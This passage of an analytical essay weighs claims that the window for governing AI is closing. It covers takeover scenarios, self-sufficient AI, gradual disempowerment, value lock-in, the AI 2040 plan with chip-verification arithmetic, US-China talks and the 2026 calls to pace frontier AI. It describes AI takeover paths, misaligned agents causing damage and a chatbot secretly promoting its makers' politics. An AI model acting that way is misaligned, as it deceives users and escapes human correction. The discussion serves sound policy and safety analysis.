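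Milkoreit and Willcock warn that climate tipping points could provoke "resource grabbing" and nationalism. The danger is greatest when the window is closing for one party and opening for its rival. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), describes states that fight because they expect to be weaker later. This differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it believes an enemy is about to strike.

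Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning today but only a 30 per cent chance in five years. Fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it. If it waits, its rival can offer as little as 20, because the first country could get no more than that by fighting then. A split of 55 to 45 today would leave both better off than war. But in five years the rival could expect 60 from a war, so it would have a reason to break the agreement. The first country may attack now because it foresees this.

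Germany in 1914 is the usual example of a closing window encouraging war. Its generals expected Russia to complete a major expansion of its army by about 1917, and some argued that war would be better sooner than later. Historians disagree about how much this reasoning influenced the decision to go to war. A closing window is not enough to cause a war by itself, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had atomic bombs. Levy treats the preventive motive as one cause among several.

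In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera argues that war is more likely when leaders see a closing window of opportunity, and that the windows they see are often small or imaginary. A deadline announced with too much confidence could therefore help start a conflict even if it is wrong. Before publishing a date, an analyst should ask whether everyone is running out of time or one party is losing ground to another. If one party is losing ground, the analyst should look for an agreement that would still hold after the balance shifts, such as one in which both sides give up weapons in stages.

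### Stating the claim

A deadline is easier to test, and harder to misuse, if it comes with the assumptions behind it. Here are the newspaper version of the IPCC's finding and the date from Aengenheyster and colleagues:

| What a claim should state | "Twelve years left" | The 2035 date |
|---|---|---|
| What must survive, and how much of it | A world without a "catastrophe" | A climate less than 2 °C warmer in 2100 |
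| The action set | Unstated | The share of clean energy rises by two percentage points a year |
| The probability of success | Unstated | 67 per cent |
| What would change the date | Unstated | A rise of five points a year adds ten years; carbon removal adds six to ten |

A complete claim about the invented bay can be short. The fish need a stock of about 2,000 tonnes to breed. If the villages take four years to close the bay and overfish by 1,000 tonnes a year until it is closed, they must start closing it by year 4 to have an even chance of keeping that stock. For better odds, they must start sooner. Halving the overfishing now would move the date for an even chance to year 12.

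The analyst should also say in advance what will still be worth doing if the villages miss the date. If she later changes the date, she should explain whether the villages gained time by fishing less or a new survey found more fish. Time gained by fishing less would be a reason to keep the policy that achieved it, while a higher fish count would be a reason to check her other estimates.

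## Judging claims that the window for governing AI is closing

Writers on the long-run future talk about closing windows more often for AI than for anything else. The substrate is people's ability to correct the course of AI development. One possible floor is that someone can still find a serious fault in the most capable AI systems and make the developers repair those systems or switch them off. A complete claim also needs an action set and a probability of success.

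### Too late before any takeover

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* sketches three ways to lose this ability while people still hold every government office.

In the first scenario, a company has built an AI system that plans and acts better than any human. The company keeps it isolated from the outside world because nobody knows how to *align* it, or make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Other companies will soon have similar systems and will release them, because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The first company can resist only by releasing its own system, which is just as dangerous. AI might take years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo considers the outcome already settled.

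In the second, weak and specialised AI systems spread through the economy. They improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and they are so profitable that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power.

In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion. The factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and politics has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take a warning seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the people who worry about AI fall out with one another or get worse at finding out what is true.

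| Scenario | What people can do | What an analyst could measure | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are about to release dangerous systems | Persuade each rival before it finishes | Months between the leading developers, compared with the months an agreement takes | A government could order all of them to stop |
| Profits block regulation | Pass laws against well-funded opposition | Whether any regulator has made a large developer delay or withdraw a product | A serious accident could change voters' minds |
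| Persuasion ruins public debate | Win arguments in public | Whether opposing parties accept the same findings after an accident | Rival propagandists may partly cancel one another out |

With perfect coordination, people could still escape all three situations. The rivals could leave their systems in the box, for example. The scenarios describe a point of no return for people who can persuade others but cannot command them, so judging them depends on evidence about politics as much as evidence about AI.

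The first scenario has a deadline that an analyst could estimate. If the rivals are six months behind and an agreement takes two years, talks have to begin at least eighteen months before the leading company finishes its system, so waiting until a dangerous system exists would be too late.

### AI systems that no longer need people

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a much later milestone called *self-sufficient AI*. This means AI systems that control enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep increasing their own numbers even if every human died. She discusses it with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks AI systems would have to reach this point before they could drive humanity to extinction.

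If people could coordinate perfectly, the point at which AI systems no longer depend on human labour would be a natural place to mark the window's close, because until then people could in principle stop them by refusing to work. But this assumes a worldwide strike that nobody breaks, even in power stations that the strikers also need. Cotra points out that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a few willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough to keep them running. She calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy.

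She would like somebody to track how many people the world's AI systems need, which she guesses is tens of millions today. Suppose the number is 30 million, and coercion becomes easy at 1,000. The number then has to halve about fifteen times, which means every eight months to get there in ten years, or every forty months to get there in fifty. After three years, the faster pace would leave about 1.4 million people and the slower one about 16 million, so even a rough count could be enough to distinguish them. The decline may not be steady, though, because the last few jobs could be the hardest to automate.

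Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Six years earlier, he had written that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. He doubts that robots will soon match the human hand or run for years without expensive repairs. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads.

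Cotra replies that weak AI limits robots more than weak hardware does. Companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems on the work of chip factories, and a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error. It might skip humanoid robots and design tiny machines that copy themselves. Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to watch, including how many robots companies build and how well the robots' hands work. Lee would also track the cost of repairs.

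The strongest objection to using self-sufficiency as the boundary is that AI systems could take control while they still need people. Lee thinks an AI system could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. So his long forecast offers only weak reassurance that people will be able to correct AI development for a long time.

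### Influence that fades and power that lasts

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the future without any AI system seizing it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, that reason weakens, and a loss of influence in one area makes losses in other areas more likely. For example, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen when voters want those companies restrained.

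Competition limits the options of firms and governments, because any that refuse to use AI fall behind. An analyst could measure the share of national income that goes to wages, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and the number of important decisions that no human reviews.

One objection is that people can keep power without being useful, since politicians court the votes of pensioners, who do no paid work. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on other human workers, so their example is weak evidence about a society that depends on none. A more serious difficulty is that nobody has identified a threshold, such as a share of income below which people could no longer vote themselves more. Until somebody does, the argument can't be used to estimate when the window will close, even if it is right that the window is closing.

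Power could also become permanent quickly. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could let an institution keep the same values for millions of years or longer. Human rulers die and their successors bring different values, but software doesn't age, and identical copies can check one another for errors. If such an institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, nobody could remove it.

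Outsiders would have to act before any group could reach that position. They could watch how much of the world's computing power one group controls, and whether anyone outside the group can inspect how it trains its AI systems. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo gave the example of a chatbot with 100 million users that secretly promotes the political views of its company's leaders. Outsiders would have a better chance of catching this if they could inspect the chatbot's training.

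Finnveden and his co-authors argue that lock-in is feasible, which is much weaker than showing that it is likely. Rival powers might prevent one another from dominating, for example. Lock-in of this kind also requires AI systems that reliably do what their rulers want, so progress on alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but a permanent dictatorship easier. Kokotajlo similarly argues that an army of perfectly obedient superhuman AI systems might help a company's chief executive take over the country.

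### Whether anyone could still verify an agreement

Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *AI 2040* is a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays *superintelligence* from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at everything and is faster and cheaper. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict that it will happen. Without a deal, Kokotajlo himself expects superintelligence before 2030.

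The scenario compares Plan A with four alternatives:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races at full speed |
| C | Slows down by a few months but keeps its lead over China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, by export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slow and fully transparent advance |
| S | Agrees with China to shut down the race to superintelligence |

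*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty closer to Plan S. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely. Governments would introduce the treaty in stages.

Under Plan A, all new AI chips would go to data centres with inspectors from several countries. The centres that train new systems would publish everything they do. Other centres, which only answer users' questions, could keep their work private, but the connections between their chips would be so slow that training a new system there would be extremely inefficient. If developers learned to train well over slow connections, inspectors could no longer rely on this limit, and dispersed chips would become as worrying as large data centres.

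The case that inspectors could find the chips is fairly strong today. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise another interview with Kokotajlo, about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

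The remaining 1.5 per cent matters more as training gets cheaper. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips when an agreement begins, so that 150,000 are missing, and that building a dangerous system would take 4 million chips for a year. If better methods divide that number by g each year, the hidden chips become sufficient after

ln(4,000,000 / 150,000) / ln g

years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that such methods used to make training about three times as efficient every year. With g = 3, the answer is three years.

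| Chips still missing | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency rises 50% a year | Efficiency rises 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3 years | 8 years | 18 years |
| 15,000 | 5 years | 14 years | 31 years |

The chip numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores chips that break down, but it still shows that slowing research can lengthen the window more than finding more chips does. If efficiency triples every year, finding nine tenths of the missing chips adds only two years, while slowing the improvement to 50 per cent a year adds five.

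In Plan A, Kokotajlo wants developers to publish their research so that everyone can check it and companies in more countries can catch up, which would prevent a monopoly. Publication would make cheating easier to spot in declared data centres, but a secret project could use the same research to make faster progress. If more companies catch up, there would also be more parties that have to keep the agreement.

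A breakdown of the deal would be dangerous too. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. Suppose that, at the start of a deal, getting from fully automated AI research to superintelligence would take a year. If computing power grows a hundredfold before the deal breaks down, it would take little more than a month, and the parties would have no time to negotiate again.

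Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the parties could destroy all the data centres built since the deal began. That would return computing power to its original level but would not erase the published methods, so the parties would still have less time than when they started.

Even a successful Plan A might bring people closer to gradual disempowerment. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, the plan would need another way to keep institutions doing so.

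### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

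President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*). He also told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced an agreement that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

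An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and exchanging testing methods may make it easier to agree later on what to inspect. But nothing the two governments announced would let either check what the other is training. The military promise would also be very hard to verify, because an outside observer cannot tell whether a human or a machine chose a target.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the summit would not change America's basic decision to compete.

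These restrictions have opposite effects on the window. They may keep Chinese developers further behind, which gives American companies more room to slow down. But Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. Inspectors could not use foreign manufacturers' sales records to trace those chips, so China would have to let them into its own factories.

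Kokotajlo thinks he may have been wrong to put serious American regulation after a deal with China in his scenario. He now expects the regulation to come first and to make a deal more likely.

### Dates and demands in 2026

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown rather than begin one.

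The request sets no date or boundary, but it identifies a missing option: a way to slow AI down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies can't create this option alone because no single laboratory can risk slowing down while the others continue. The letter is also evidence against the idea that Kokotajlo's second scenario has already come true, since many of the people who profit from AI were asking for a way to slow it down.

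In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators behind several state AI laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a common pace, and to keep working together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. The appeal is less definite than it sounds, because it gives a condition for ending the slowdown but no date after which it would be too late to begin.

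Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, came closer to specifying a boundary that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up. In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to improve alignment. He also warned that misaligned AI agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. That forecast is easy to test, but the world could recover from such a loss.

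The sentence about an extra year or two gives no date for starting, but one follows from a few more assumptions. In January, Amodei had predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, as Fortune (2026) reported at the time. Suppose this is the critical level, that it would arrive in January 2028, and that progress is steady until then. If companies cut their pace to a fraction p with r years left, they gain

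r × (1/p − 1)

years.

| Pace after the slowdown | Latest start to gain one year | Latest start to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| A quarter | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| A tenth | December 2027 | November 2027 |

A gentle slowdown therefore has to begin much earlier than a drastic one, and it is already too late to gain two years by halving the pace. These dates depend on the accuracy of the forecast behind them. Fortune noted that Amodei had been largely accurate about when some capabilities would arrive, but less accurate about their effects. If the critical level arrives a year later than forecast, every date in the table also shifts a year later.

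Progress might instead speed up as AI systems take over AI research. Amodei wrote that this was "starting to happen", though not yet fully autonomously, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Kokotajlo said in August that AI systems were writing huge amounts of code at the leading companies but had not fully automated the research.

The work that people still do limits how fast research can go. If AI systems did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast, and better systems could not raise that limit without taking over more of the human work. If people did only a hundredth, the limit would be a hundred times the old pace. Heavy use of AI in research does not prove that acceleration is self-sustaining, but the limit could rise very quickly once little human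 work is left. An analyst should measure how much of the research still has to wait for people, not how much code AI systems write.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation that include a speed limit meant to prevent fully automated self-improvement, as Mowshowitz describes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Regulators could try to define and measure fully automated self-improvement, and the limit doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of when it will happen.

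Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

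Both men want the risk to be very small, so they disagree mainly about how long alignment will take and what other countries will do. Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months. Amodei's "year or two" is at least twice that, so his plan also depends on China slowing down, willingly or because it lacks chips. If alignment takes ten years, inspectors have to be able to verify an agreement for that long. In the example with 150,000 missing chips, verification would fail after eight years, even if training became only 50 per cent more efficient each year.
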